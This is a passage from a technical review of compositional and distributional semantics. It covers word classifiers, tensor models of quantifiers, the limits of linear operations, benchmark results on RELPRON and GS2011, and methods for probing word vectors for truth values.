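| some apple is not food | true | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| every apple is red | false | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| some apple is red | true | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

(These figures follow the usual convention in logic that "every apple is food" is true if there are no apples.)

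All three give sensible answers here, but separate draws stop doing so in a larger world. Suppose there were 100 slightly different versions of each of the four things, with nearly the same scores. With separate draws, the probability of "every apple is food" would fall to about 0.0004, because there would be many more chances for an exception. With one threshold per word, it would stay at about 0.94, because similar things are usually on the same side of the threshold.

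The shared threshold makes "every apple is food" certain because *food* never scores lower than *apple*, the same condition that makes *food* a hypernym of *apple*. But the shared threshold gives the wrong answer in Fine's case. *Red* and *orange* both score 0.5 for the object, so they are either both true or both false, and "red or orange" gets 0.5, as in fuzzy logic. Emerson's solution removes the trivial truth values, but how well it works depends on how the words' boundaries vary together.

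It can also take a lot of calculation, Emerson notes, because it means averaging over all 2ᴺ precise predicates for N different pixies. Thresholds reduce the number, and in the example they produce only 5 of the 16 possible extensions for *apple*.

### Generics and donkeys

*Few* and *many* have no exact cut-off, so Emerson gives them a curve that turns the conditional probability into a probability of truth. For *many*, the two probabilities are equal. He uses the same rule for generic sentences, such as "dogs bark", "ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry malaria". In the example, "apples are food" is true with probability 0.96 and "apples are red" with probability 0.50.

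That seems too simple for "mosquitoes carry malaria", since many mosquitoes don't. Emerson adopts an explanation from Tessler and Goodman, who argue that the literal meaning of a generic is simple and the complications come from how people communicate. A listener considers why a speaker would choose this sentence. Most kinds of animal never carry malaria, so even a small share of mosquitoes carrying it is worth mentioning.

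Generics also don't require averaging over precise predicates. Emerson shows that using the original classifiers directly gives approximately the same result. With one threshold per word, and leaving out cases with no apples, the full calculation for the example gives 0.97 for "apples are food" and 0.52 for "apples are red", while the direct method gives 0.96 and 0.50. Emerson connects this with evidence that generics are easier than precise quantifiers for children to learn and for adults to process. The connection is suggestive at most, because it assumes that people do a similar calculation.

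The title of Emerson's paper is a donkey sentence, which poses another problem. The traditional example is "every farmer who owns a donkey feeds it". If we translate this sentence into logic piece by piece, *it* ends up outside the part of the formula that introduces the donkey. Emerson attaches a generic quantifier to *it*. For example, if every farmer who owns donkeys feeds at least 70 per cent of them, the sentence is true with a probability of 0.7. For "farmers who own donkeys feed them", the probability is simply that of a farmer feeding a donkey, given that the farmer owns it.

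All of this describes how to use a trained model, but Emerson doesn't train one in that paper. In 2017, Emerson and Copestake planned to test their model on people's judgments about, for instance, whether all, most, some, few or no tricycles are small.

### Adding and multiplying word vectors

The easiest ways to combine word vectors are to add them or to multiply them number by number. Emerson reports that Mitchell and Lapata compared various methods and found that multiplication worked best, and that many later studies have confirmed that both methods are effective. But neither method reflects word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector.

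The results are also harder to interpret than the original vectors. If we multiply the count vectors for *cherry* and *digital*, the number for *pie* is 442 × 5 = 2,210, which isn't a count of anything.

Neural networks can take word order into account, but Emerson and Copestake object that the networks' representations have no inherent logical interpretation. This objection is about what we can read from the networks' operations, not what the networks can do. Emerson and Copestake also argue that a fixed-size vector can't hold the full meaning of an arbitrarily long text, whereas a logical formula can grow with the text.

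### Words as tensors

*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) instead combines vectors according to grammar. Baroni and colleagues developed a similar approach. A noun is a vector. An intransitive verb is a matrix, or table of numbers, that turns a noun's vector into a sentence's vector. A transitive verb needs a subject and an object, so it is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Vectors, matrices and larger blocks are all called tensors.

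The subject and the object go into different sides of the verb's block of numbers, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can have different results. But if noun and sentence vectors each have 300 numbers, the block for one transitive verb has 27 million.

*A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations* (Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette, 2011) describes the principle as making a sentence's meaning a linear function of the tensor product of its words' meanings. The tensor product takes one number from each word's meaning and multiplies them together, for every possible combination. "Linear" means that adding inputs adds their outputs, and doubling an input doubles its output.

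Tensors can also represent logic directly, as Grefenstette (2013) showed in *Towards a Formal Distributional Semantics*. He writes "true" as (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), and gives each thing in the world its own dimension. A predicate is then a matrix with one column for each thing. In the example, with a cut-off of one half, *red* is:

| | red apple | green apple | red ball | carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
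| true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The red ball is the vector (0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the matrix by it picks out the third column, (1, 0), so the ball is red. The same method works for transitive verbs. In Grefenstette's example, Mary loves herself and John, but John loves only himself. His block for *loves* makes "Mary loves John" true and "John loves Mary" false.

*And*, *or* and *not* are also tensors in this system. They accept probabilities as well as definite truth values, and the resulting probabilities of true and false still add up to 1. If we replace the 1s and 0s in the matrices with the classifiers' probabilities, the tensor for *and* gives the red apple 0.91, as before. It multiplies the same two numbers, so it relies on the same assumption of independence. Classifiers therefore handle connectives no better than these tensors do.

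Word classifiers have an advantage over Grefenstette's matrix for new things, because the matrix is only a lookup table. Grefenstette acknowledges that the vectors in most distributional models don't cleanly represent the elements of a logical domain, and he leaves open how to learn vectors that do.

### Why "every" is not linear

Grefenstette proved that *every* and *some* are not linear in his system. He represents a set as a vector with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everything else, so the empty set is all zeros, and multiplying it by 5 leaves it unchanged. If *every* were linear, its output would also be multiplied by 5, but the output stays "true".

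Since this proof depends on the empty set being all zeros, one might hope that a different encoding would avoid the problem. Quigley (2026), in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*, shows that an obvious alternative doesn't. Quigley encodes each set as a matrix like the one for *red*, with a row for false as well as a row for true, so that even the empty set contains some 1s. The problem is already visible in a world with just two apples, A and B:

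| What is red | every apple is red | some apple is red | apple A is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrices for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as those for "A only" and "B only", so the outputs of a linear operation must also have the same sum for each pair. For *every*, the outputs add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. For *some*, they add up to 1 and 2. Only "apple A is red" passes this test, with a sum of 1 for both pairs.

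Quigley proves that this pattern holds for any finite number of things. The only yes-or-no questions about a set that are linear in this encoding are whether a particular thing is in it, whether a particular thing is not in it, and questions that always have the same answer. *Every*, *some*, *no* and *most* are not linear when the restriction contains at least two things, and "at least three" and "exactly three" are not linear when it contains at least three.

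The result extends to intensional semantics, which interprets words such as *necessarily*, *always* and *believe* by considering other possible worlds or times. "Necessarily" means "in every accessible world", that is, every world that counts as possible from the current one, so it is linear only if at most one world is accessible. "At the next moment" is linear because it concerns a single time.

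### A dimension for every set

*A Generalised Quantifier Theory of Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Hedges and Sadrzadeh, 2016) keeps quantifiers linear by using a much larger space, in which every possible set of things has its own dimension. The example has 16 such sets. "Every apple" becomes the sum of the 4 sets that contain both apples, and "some apple" becomes the sum of the 12 sets that contain at least one. To evaluate "every apple is red", we check whether the set of red apples is one of the 4. That set contains only one apple, so it isn't, and the sentence is false. It is one of the 12, so "some apple is red" is true.

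Hedges and Sadrzadeh prove that their system always agrees with the standard theory of quantifiers. But their system needs 2ᴺ dimensions for a world of N things, while the matrices in Quigley's encoding span only N + 1. For 100 things, that is about 10³⁰ dimensions compared with 101.

They also propose text-based versions, in which the dimensions can stand for sets of context words. A quantifier's weights can then reflect how often things occur together in a corpus. Such a number can be useful for comparing sentences, but it measures word use and is not a truth value.

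### A sum followed by a decision

An alternative that needs fewer dimensions is to accept one step that isn't linear. Quigley shows that we can calculate quantifiers and operators such as *necessarily* with a linear sum followed by a decision. For "every apple is food", we count the apples that aren't food and check whether the total is zero. For *most*, we compare two counts. For *probably*, we check whether the sentence is true in more than half of the accessible worlds. This needs only one dimension for each thing or world, plus the decision.

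A word classifier has the same structure, with the sigmoid as an approximate decision step. Grefenstette's and Quigley's proofs therefore apply only to systems whose operations are all linear. A vector system that allows a decision step can calculate quantifiers too, so the proofs don't show that vectors are worse at logic than classifiers.

The limit on linear operations is still a difference in kind, because no amount of computing power will make *every* linear in Quigley's N + 1 dimensions. Ordinary word vectors also differ in kind from both classifiers and Grefenstette's tensors, because they lack the entities and truth values that the rules for *and* and *every* require. Whether a fixed calculation could recover truth values from such vectors is a separate question.

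Systems that have entities and truth values differ mostly in the computing resources they need. Hedges and Sadrzadeh's approach needs 2ᴺ dimensions, and Emerson's precise quantifiers can require an average over 2ᴺ predicates. Thresholds and decision steps avoid most of this computation in both cases. Classifiers add a way to judge things that aren't in the table, provided that someone can supply their features.

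## How do classifier models score on tests of meaning?

A classifier can follow the rules of logic and still misrepresent what its word means. The classifiers trained on Wikipedia, for example, were poor at recognising that *animal* is more general than *dog*. Researchers have also tested such models on how similar two words are, which noun fits a description, and what a verb means with a particular subject and object.

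### Similar words and related words

In a word-similarity test, people rate how similar pairs of words are, and a program scores the same pairs. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the program ranks the pairs in the same order as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 test only similarity, while WordSim-353 has separate parts for similarity and relatedness. Emerson and Copestake want their classifiers to score low on the relatedness part, because two words can share a topic, as *painter* and *painting* do, but be true of very different things.

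| Model | SimLex nouns | SimLex verbs | WordSim similarity | WordSim relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, full text | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Word2vec, verbs and their nouns only | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| The same vectors, made sparse | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Classifiers, 2016 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Classifiers, 2017 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

In their 2016 paper, Emerson and Copestake counted the relatedness score of 0.01 as a success. But those classifiers started from the sparse vectors in the row above, and training also nearly halved their similarity score, so the low relatedness score may partly reflect a weak model. The 2017 figures are better evidence, because the similarity score recovered to 0.60 while the relatedness score stayed low, at 0.16.

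Emerson and Copestake also changed their scoring method between the two papers. In 2016, they compared the classifiers' weights by cosine, as if the weights were word vectors. In 2017, they multiplied the probability that the first word is true of something, given that the second is, by the probability that the second is true, given that the first is. This score has a logical interpretation. With it, the classifiers did slightly better than word2vec on SimLex and on SimVerb (0.26 against 0.21), but worse on MEN (0.52 against 0.62), which measures relatedness.

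Newer models score much higher than both. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports correlations on SimLex-999 of 0.71 to 0.77 for representations taken from large language models, depending on the comparison method, and 0.58 for BERT.

### Matching a noun to a description

*RELPRON* (2016), by Rimell, Maillard and colleagues, provides a test that requires combining words. It pairs nouns with short descriptions, such as *telescope* with "device that astronomer use" (the words are in their dictionary forms). The test set has 73 nouns and 569 descriptions, up to ten of which are correct for each noun. For each noun, the program ranks all 569 descriptions and should put the correct ones first.

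The measure is mean average precision. Suppose a noun has three correct descriptions and a program ranks them first, second and sixth. At each of these ranks, we calculate the share of descriptions so far that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6. The noun's score is the average of these, 0.83, and the final score is the mean over all nouns. A random order would score about 0.02, and people would score close to 1.

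Emerson compared three methods in 2020:

- **Vector addition** adds the word2vec vectors for *device*, *astronomer* and *use*, with tuned weights, and compares the sum with the vector for *telescope*.
- **The Pixie Autoencoder** infers the pixie of a device that an astronomer uses, then applies the classifier for *telescope* to it.
- **BERT** fills in a blank at the end of "a device that an astronomer uses is a", and the score is the probability it gives to *telescope*.

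| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Vector addition | 0.474 |
| Pixie Autoencoder | 0.189 |
| BERT | 0.186 |
| Pixie Autoencoder and vector addition | 0.489 |
| BERT and vector addition | 0.479 |

The crudest of the three models scored much higher than the other two. *Astronomer* and *telescope* occur in the same texts, so their vectors are close, and a program can match them without any information about what astronomers do with telescopes. Emerson tentatively suggested that the other two models scored lower because they don't capture this similarity in topic.

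Adding the scores of the Pixie Autoencoder's classifiers to those of vector addition gave a small but significant improvement (p < 0.01), while adding BERT's did not (p > 0.2). So the classifiers had learned something that was not in the vectors. But the weaker classifiers of 2017, which scored 0.16 alone, had also reached 0.49 when combined with vectors. Emerson concluded that whatever the Pixie Autoencoder had learned beyond the 2017 classifiers was already in the vectors.

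### Descriptions that contain the wrong answer

Some descriptions in RELPRON, called confounders, contain one of the dataset's other nouns. For example, "activity that soil supports" describes farming but contains *soil*, which is another of the nouns. Adding the word vectors includes the vector for *soil*, so the sum is bound to be close to that vector. Emerson counted 27 confounders in the test set, and vector addition ranked all of them among the top four descriptions for the wrong noun. The Pixie Autoencoder ranked them much lower, at a mean rank of 171, and BERT ranked them lower still, at 266.

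A random order would produce a mean rank of 285, so these ranks are less impressive than they look. A model that matches few descriptions to any noun will avoid most confounders even if it doesn't capture their meaning, and in this experiment BERT was close to random on them. The 2017 combined model's results are a better sign, because it improved on vector addition overall and also moved 9 of the 27 confounders out of the top ten.

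### The missing full stop

Emerson tried many wordings to make BERT as competitive as possible. The best one used singular nouns with *a* or *an*, even where this was ungrammatical, and scored 0.206 on the development set, a separate set of nouns for tuning. Choosing the right articles by hand lowered the score to 0.192, and using plurals lowered it to 0.089.

Punctuation mattered more than any of these changes. Lo and colleagues found in 2023 that BERT scored 0.200 on the test set without a full stop after the blank and 0.667 with one. Without it, BERT often gave a probability of over 90 per cent to a full stop as the missing word. Emerson had reported that the Pixie Autoencoder outperformed BERT, but on RELPRON that comparison is now out of date.

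The 2023 classifiers improved greatly too, to 0.580, and Sullivan (2025), in *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling*, added results for the larger version of BERT and for versions retrained on less text:

| Model | Training text | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2023 | 254 million word occurrences | 0.580 |
| BERT, base | 3.3 billion | 0.667 |
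| BERT, large | 3.3 billion | 0.768 |
| BERT, base, retrained | 508 million | 0.147 |
| BERT, large, retrained | 508 million | 0.047 |

The classifiers thus did far better than BERT when both learned from a few hundred million words. This may be due more to the parser than to the classifiers. Sullivan built a neural network that resembles BERT and has no word classifiers, but reads the same kind of logical graph as Functional Distributional Semantics. Trained on the parsable part of the 508 million words, it scored 0.651 on a subset of RELPRON without names or unknown words. The original BERT base scored 0.690 on the same subset. Sullivan argues that such a model learns faster because the active and passive forms of a sentence have the same graph, so it doesn't have to learn that they mean the same thing.

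The Pixie Autoencoder also had parsed input, so that can't be the whole explanation. The 2023 model can also pick up the topic from the rest of the sentence, which the Pixie Autoencoder never saw in training. Lo and colleagues suggest that their model combines the strengths of vectors and classifiers. They changed the training objective and the pixies at the same time, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

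Lo and colleagues count 33 confounders. Both versions of their model and BERT gave these confounders mean ranks between 65 and 70, much closer to the top than the Pixie Autoencoder's 171, although all three were far better at the task than the Pixie Autoencoder.

GPT-type language models appear to have no published scores on RELPRON or the verb test GS2011. The recent results on SimLex suggest that current models would do better than BERT.

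### What a verb means beside its subject and object

GS2011 tests whether a program can use context to interpret an ambiguous verb. *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh, 2011) introduced it to evaluate a tensor-based model. In "service meet need", the verb *meet* is close in meaning to *satisfy* but not to *visit*. Twenty-five people rated 199 such pairs of verbs from 1 to 7, producing 2,500 judgements.

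Researchers calculate the rank correlation with either people's individual judgements or the average judgement for each pair. Averaging removes some of the disagreement between people, which raises the scores, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

With the Pixie Autoencoder, we can infer the pixie for the meeting in "service meet need" and calculate the probability that *satisfy* is true of it. We can also infer the pixie from "service satisfy need", apply the classifier for *meet*, and average the two results. But in many pairs the second verb makes no sense with the given nouns, as in "system visit criterion", so there is little point in inferring what such an event is like. Following an argument by Van de Cruys and colleagues, Emerson therefore also reported results for the first direction alone, which starts from the original verb.

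| Method | Separate judgements | Averaged judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pixie Autoencoder, both directions | 0.306 | 0.374 |
| Pixie Autoencoder, one direction | 0.406 | 0.504 |
| BERT, 2020 | 0.337 | 0.446 |
| BERT, 2023 | 0.394 | 0.519 |
| Classifiers, 2023 | 0.444 | 0.552 |
| Agreement between people | 0.578 | 0.739 |

In the original comparison, whether the Pixie Autoencoder beat BERT depended on the choice of direction. With one direction, it did significantly better than BERT on separate judgements (p < 0.01) but not on averaged ones (p = 0.18). With both directions, it did worse. The reason for using one direction is sound, but GS2011 has no development set for making such choices beforehand. When Lo and colleagues used the wording that had worked best on RELPRON, including its full stop, BERT scored about the same as the Pixie Autoencoder had with one direction.

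The 2023 classifiers' lead is better supported. Lo and colleagues also tested them on GS2013, which has new ratings for the same pairs, and on GS2012, which adds adjectives ("social service meet educational need"). The better of their two versions significantly outperformed BERT on separate judgements across the three datasets (p < 0.02). On GS2012 it scored 0.449 and BERT scored 0.404, while agreement between people was 0.459.

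On GS2011, classifiers score lower than a 2015 model by Hashimoto and Tsuruoka that represents verbs as matrices. That model reached 0.614 on averaged judgements with a similar amount of Wikipedia text. Lo and colleagues think the matrices help because they let a verb interact directly with its subject and object, which their own simple classifiers barely allow.

### Which choices change the score

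A researcher who uses a classifier model on RELPRON doesn't need to search for a good wording, because the model's definition determines how to calculate whether *telescope* is true of the device in the description. The logical graphs leave out punctuation, and the classifiers ignore articles. With BERT, a full stop changed the score by 0.467 without changing the meaning of the sentence.

Classifier scores depend on choices too, such as the direction of the comparison on GS2011. A person can state that choice in plain words (is this meeting also a satisfying, or is this satisfying also a meeting?) and give reasons for it. Choices about the encoder can be harder to justify this way. Lo and colleagues trained two versions of their model, one with a nonlinear function applied to the encoder's averaged embeddings and one without. The version with the function scored 0.477 on RELPRON, and the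 version without it scored 0.580. This part of the encoder has no role in logic, so truth conditions can't explain why the function lowered the score.

Accuracy and inspectability are separate. We can use both the Pixie Autoencoder and the 2023 classifiers to answer the same logical question, although one is right far more often than the other. We can't use vector addition to answer that question, but it scores much higher than the Pixie Autoencoder on RELPRON.

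The tests don't check the truth values either, because both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gave *telescope* a probability of 0.002 for every correct description and 0.001 for every incorrect one. It would get a perfect result for that noun, but with a cut-off of one half it would count *telescope* as false of the device that astronomers use.

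## How much about truth can be read out of ordinary word vectors?

We may be able to calculate some truth values from a word vector, even though it doesn't contain them. The usual method is to train a probe on the vectors of words whose properties we know, then test it on the vectors of other words. If a probe can correctly predict from the vector for *alligator* that alligators are dangerous, the vector contains information about the animals as well as about the word's neighbours. Probes have had mixed success since 2015. In 2026, Quigley defined what complete success would require and tested two well-known sets of vectors against that standard.

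### From vectors to "all", "most" and "some"

People can tell that every kouprey is a mammal even if they have never seen one (it is a kind of wild ox). Herbelot and Vecchi (2015), in *Building a shared world*, assumed that the way people use a word is systematically related to such beliefs. They tried to convert each word's vector into a list of properties, with a number for how many things of that kind have each one. Part of the list for *horse* would be:

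| Property | Quantifier | Number |
|---|---|---|
| is a mammal | all | 1 |
| has four legs | most | 0.95 |
| is brown | some | 0.35 |
| is scaly | no | 0 |

The properties came from the McRae norms, for which 725 people listed properties of 541 concepts, such as *chair* and *accordion*. Three annotators chose a quantifier for each pair of concept and property. Each quantifier counts as a number, such as 0.05 for *few*. Herbelot and Vecchi fitted a linear map from the vectors to these numbers on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 141. They also used a second dataset, with judgements on 54 properties for each of 72 animals.

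With the McRae norms alone, the map's numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the annotators' choices, compared with 0.62 between the annotators themselves. On the animal dataset, the map reached 0.64. Training on both datasets raised the correlation for the animals in the McRae norms from 0.42 to 0.67, as high as the agreement between annotators.

Some of this success had little to do with the vectors. *Mapping distributional to model-theoretic semantic spaces* (Dernoncourt, 2016) compared the map with a program that ignores the word and always gives each property the value that was most common for it in the training data.

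| Method | McRae norms | Animal dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map from word2vec, 2015 result | 0.346 | 0.634 |
| The same, average of 1,000 new runs | 0.332 | 0.572 |
| Linear map from random vectors | 0.087 | 0.419 |
| Most common value, no vectors | 0.522 | 0.554 |

The program that ignores words did much better than the map on the McRae norms and almost as well on the animals, because most properties have one dominant answer. Almost no animal is a cat, for example, so "no" is nearly always right for that property. The vectors contributed something, since random vectors scored lower than word2vec on both datasets. Dernoncourt didn't repeat the test in which the map had matched the annotators, so we don't know how much of that result came from the vectors.

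Herbelot and Vecchi also turned the numbers back into sentences such as "Some bears are brown". By their count, 73 per cent of the sentences were true, but the program hardly ever used *all*. Of 75 pairs for which the right answer was *all*, it gave *all* for 3 and *most* for 56. "Most ravens are birds" is true, but we can't conclude from it that a particular raven is a bird. The scoring favoured weaker sentences because it penalised a false sentence more heavily than a weak one.

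Herbelot and Vecchi suggest replacing the truth function of formal semantics with a "plausibility" function, which would estimate how likely a typical speaker is to agree with a sentence. They don't claim to have recovered truth conditions.

### Danger, size and colour

Property lists like the McRae norms have many gaps. For instance, people said that an axe has a blade and is dangerous, but the norms include neither property for *hatchet*. A program that treats every missing property as false will learn from some wrong answers. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, asked crowd workers to confirm which words lack a property.

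Sommerauer and Fokkens tested whether word vectors capture specific properties of things, such as being dangerous. A tiger is more like a zebra than like a firearm, so overall similarity between vectors is a poor guide to danger. If a trained classifier finds the dangerous things and a cosine comparison of whole vectors doesn't, the classifier must be using something more specific than similarity. They found initial evidence that vectors capture properties that affect how things interact, including danger, but not perceptual properties such as colour. Perhaps writers have more reason to mention that a tiger is dangerous than that it is orange.

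A probe can also work without any labelled examples. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, ordered animals by size using only the vectors of the animals and of a few adjectives:

1. Subtract the vector for *small* from the vector for *large*. The result is a direction in the vector space.
2. Do the same for every pairing of *large*, *big* and *huge* with *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and average the nine directions.
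3. Take the dot product of each animal's vector with the average. A higher result means a larger animal.

Fifty-two experiments compared the results with people's ratings, each for a different combination of category and property, such as animals and size or cities and cost. The median correlation was 0.47. When two items differed in people's ratings, the vectors put them in the same order 65 per cent of the time in the median experiment, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation was highest for first names and gender (0.94) and lowest for cities and cost (−0.15). People's ratings were very consistent, so disagreement between raters explains little of the shortfall.

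With adjectives from only one end of the scale, such as *large*, *big* and *huge*, the median correlation fell to 0.06. The direction also depends on which adjectives are used. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found an average angle of 57 degrees between one of the nine directions and the mean of the other eight. Directions for the same property therefore agree only loosely, though more than directions for different properties, which were nearly at right angles.

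This method was not trained on the ratings, so it can't have learned the answers from them. But it produces a ranking, not truth values, so we would still need a cut-off to decide whether an alligator is dangerous.

### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

When a probe does use labelled examples, it may score highly because the vectors contain the property, or because it learned the property from its training labels and used the vectors only to tell the words apart. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a way to measure the second possibility.

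They studied ELMo, a neural network that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence. Their probes used each word's vector to choose its part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so *cat* might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo's vectors can't contain these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising a tag for each.

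Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identify the real tags equally well. But the large neural network can also memorise most of the random ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of what the vectors contain. Selectivity can also rank vectors differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make it easier to identify words.

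*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. The word *love* can be a noun or a verb, so its real tag depends on the sentence, but the random tag it gets in the control task never changes. The control task is therefore unlike natural language, and the best program for it just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the vectors, which also reflects how difficult the labels are for the probe to learn.

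Researchers still use control tasks for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes of a model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. A state's position in the reasoning already predicts part of the answer, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

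Memorising is less of a concern for the property probes described earlier, because researchers test them on words that were not in the training data. Memorising the properties of *axe* doesn't help a probe with *accordion*. But a probe can still score well by learning which properties are common, as Dernoncourt showed. If a researcher trains and tests a probe on the same words, it can also succeed just because the vectors have many dimensions. Replacing the word vectors with random ones is a good control for both problems, since it keeps the labels and the number of dimensions but removes all information about the words.

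### What an exact readout requires

Suppose that every entity has a vector h. An exact readout of a predicate consists of a list of weights w and a constant b, which are the same for all entities, such that:

w·h + b = 1 if the predicate is true of the entity, and 0 if it is false

Like Grefenstette, Quigley writes truth values as pairs of numbers, but in Quigley's pairs the second number is always 1 minus the first. A readout is affine if it includes a constant term and linear if it doesn't.

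Whether exact readouts exist depends on the truth matrix, a table with a row for each predicate and a column for each entity. Quigley's example has two predicates and four people. A is a published writer and B is an unpublished one. C doesn't write but is published (perhaps as a photographer), and D neither writes nor is published.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
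| is published | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The vectors of the four people form the columns of a second table, in which each row holds the values of one dimension for A, B, C and D. We calculate w·h for everyone by multiplying each row by its weight and adding up the rows. Adding b means adding a multiple of the constant row. A predicate therefore has an exact readout if and only if its row in the truth matrix is a weighted sum of the rows of the vector table and the constant row. This observation is the core of Quigley's proof.

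It also determines how many dimensions the vectors need. The rank of a table is the number of rows left after we remove, one at a time, each row that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. None of the three rows above is a weighted sum of the other two, so the rank is 3. An affine readout includes a constant, so the vectors need at least 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions. With a linear readout they need 3, because the vectors have to supply the constant.

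Two dimensions are also enough, since we can use the truth values as coordinates. This puts A at (1, 1), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, 0), the corners of a square. Changing from unpublished to published takes B to A and D to C, and both steps are (0, 1).

Other arrangements in two dimensions also work, but they all have to be parallelograms. Any four points in a plane satisfy an equation of the form

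pA + qB + rC + sD = 0

where p, q, r and s add up to 0 but are not all 0. If we apply the readout for *writes* to both sides, A and B become 1 and C and D become 0, so p + q = 0. The readout for *is published* gives p + r = 0 in the same way. Since all four numbers add up to 0, s must equal p. Dividing by p leaves A − B − C + D = 0, or A − B = C − D, which is the equation of a parallelogram.

Word vectors are known for roughly forming such shapes. For example, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is close to *queen*. Quigley warns that the proof doesn't explain these analogies, because it applies only to vectors with exact readouts. Other researchers have derived the analogies from how often words occur together.

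The parallelogram rules out exact readouts of some predicates in two dimensions. "Writes and is published" is true only of A, so applying an exact readout of it to A − B − C + D = 0 would give 1 = 0. We can still get the right answer by reading out "writes" and "is published" separately and multiplying the results, as in the usual rule for *and*. Exact readouts also let us evaluate *every* and *some* by counting. But exact readouts of every possible predicate would require about one dimension for each entity. A single relation, such as "is the same thing as", can also require that many.

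### Telling true from false is easier

Most probes have an easier task. They only need to score the entities a predicate is true of above a threshold and the rest below it. If some weighted sum does this without mistakes, the predicate is linearly separable.

Quigley shows the difference with four entities at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and a predicate that is true of the last two. A threshold of 2.5 separates them perfectly. For an exact readout, we would need numbers a and b with a + b = 0 and 2a + b = 0, because the predicate is false of the first two entities. This makes both a and b zero, so the readout gives 0 for the third entity too, when it should give 1. The closest we can get is 0.4x − 0.5:

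| Position x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4x − 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

These numbers are on the correct side of 0.5, but they aren't truth values, so combining them can give wrong answers. Suppose two predicates are true of an entity and each gets 0.7. If *and* multiplies them, the result is 0.49, which is slightly closer to false than to true. Quigley points out that such errors can accumulate, so a system might do well on individual probes and still get a longer inference wrong. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 before combining them avoids this. The same kind of decision step makes quantifiers manageable, so separability is enough for logic as long as we allow that step.

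Lacking exact readouts doesn't make vectors worse than word classifiers, which don't have them either. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, and removing it can give an exact readout for a few things that fails when another is added. In the example with two apples, a ball and a carrot, the formula round + edible − 1 is an exact readout of *apple*, giving 1 for both apples and 0 for the other two things. But if we add a grey brick, which is not round, red or edible, the formula gives −1. No other weights would work, because the first four things already determine them. The original classifier, which keeps the sigmoid, correctly gives the brick a probability of only about 0.0003 of being an apple.

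### GloVe and word2vec

Quigley tested 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors on two truth matrices. The first uses the McRae norms and treats a property as true of a concept if at least five people listed it. Merging concepts that share a word and leaving out rare properties left 532 words (531 for word2vec) and 76 properties. The second uses WordNet categories with 30 to 500 members. It covers 6,271 nouns and 171 categories for GloVe, and 5,257 nouns and 143 categories for word2vec.

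These matrices have ranks between 77 and 166, including the constant row. So 300 dimensions are enough to read out every predicate exactly, if the vectors are arranged the right way.

Quigley measured how far each predicate was from an exact readout. The measure is 0 for an exact readout and 1 if the best readout is no better than giving every word the same value. For the four points on a line, it would be 0.45. One version of the test fits the readout to all the words. The other fits it to four fifths of them and measures the error on the rest, in turn for each fifth. The table gives medians over all predicates:

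| Truth matrix | Vectors | Error, all words | Random vectors | Error, held-out words | Random vectors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | GloVe | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| McRae norms | word2vec | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
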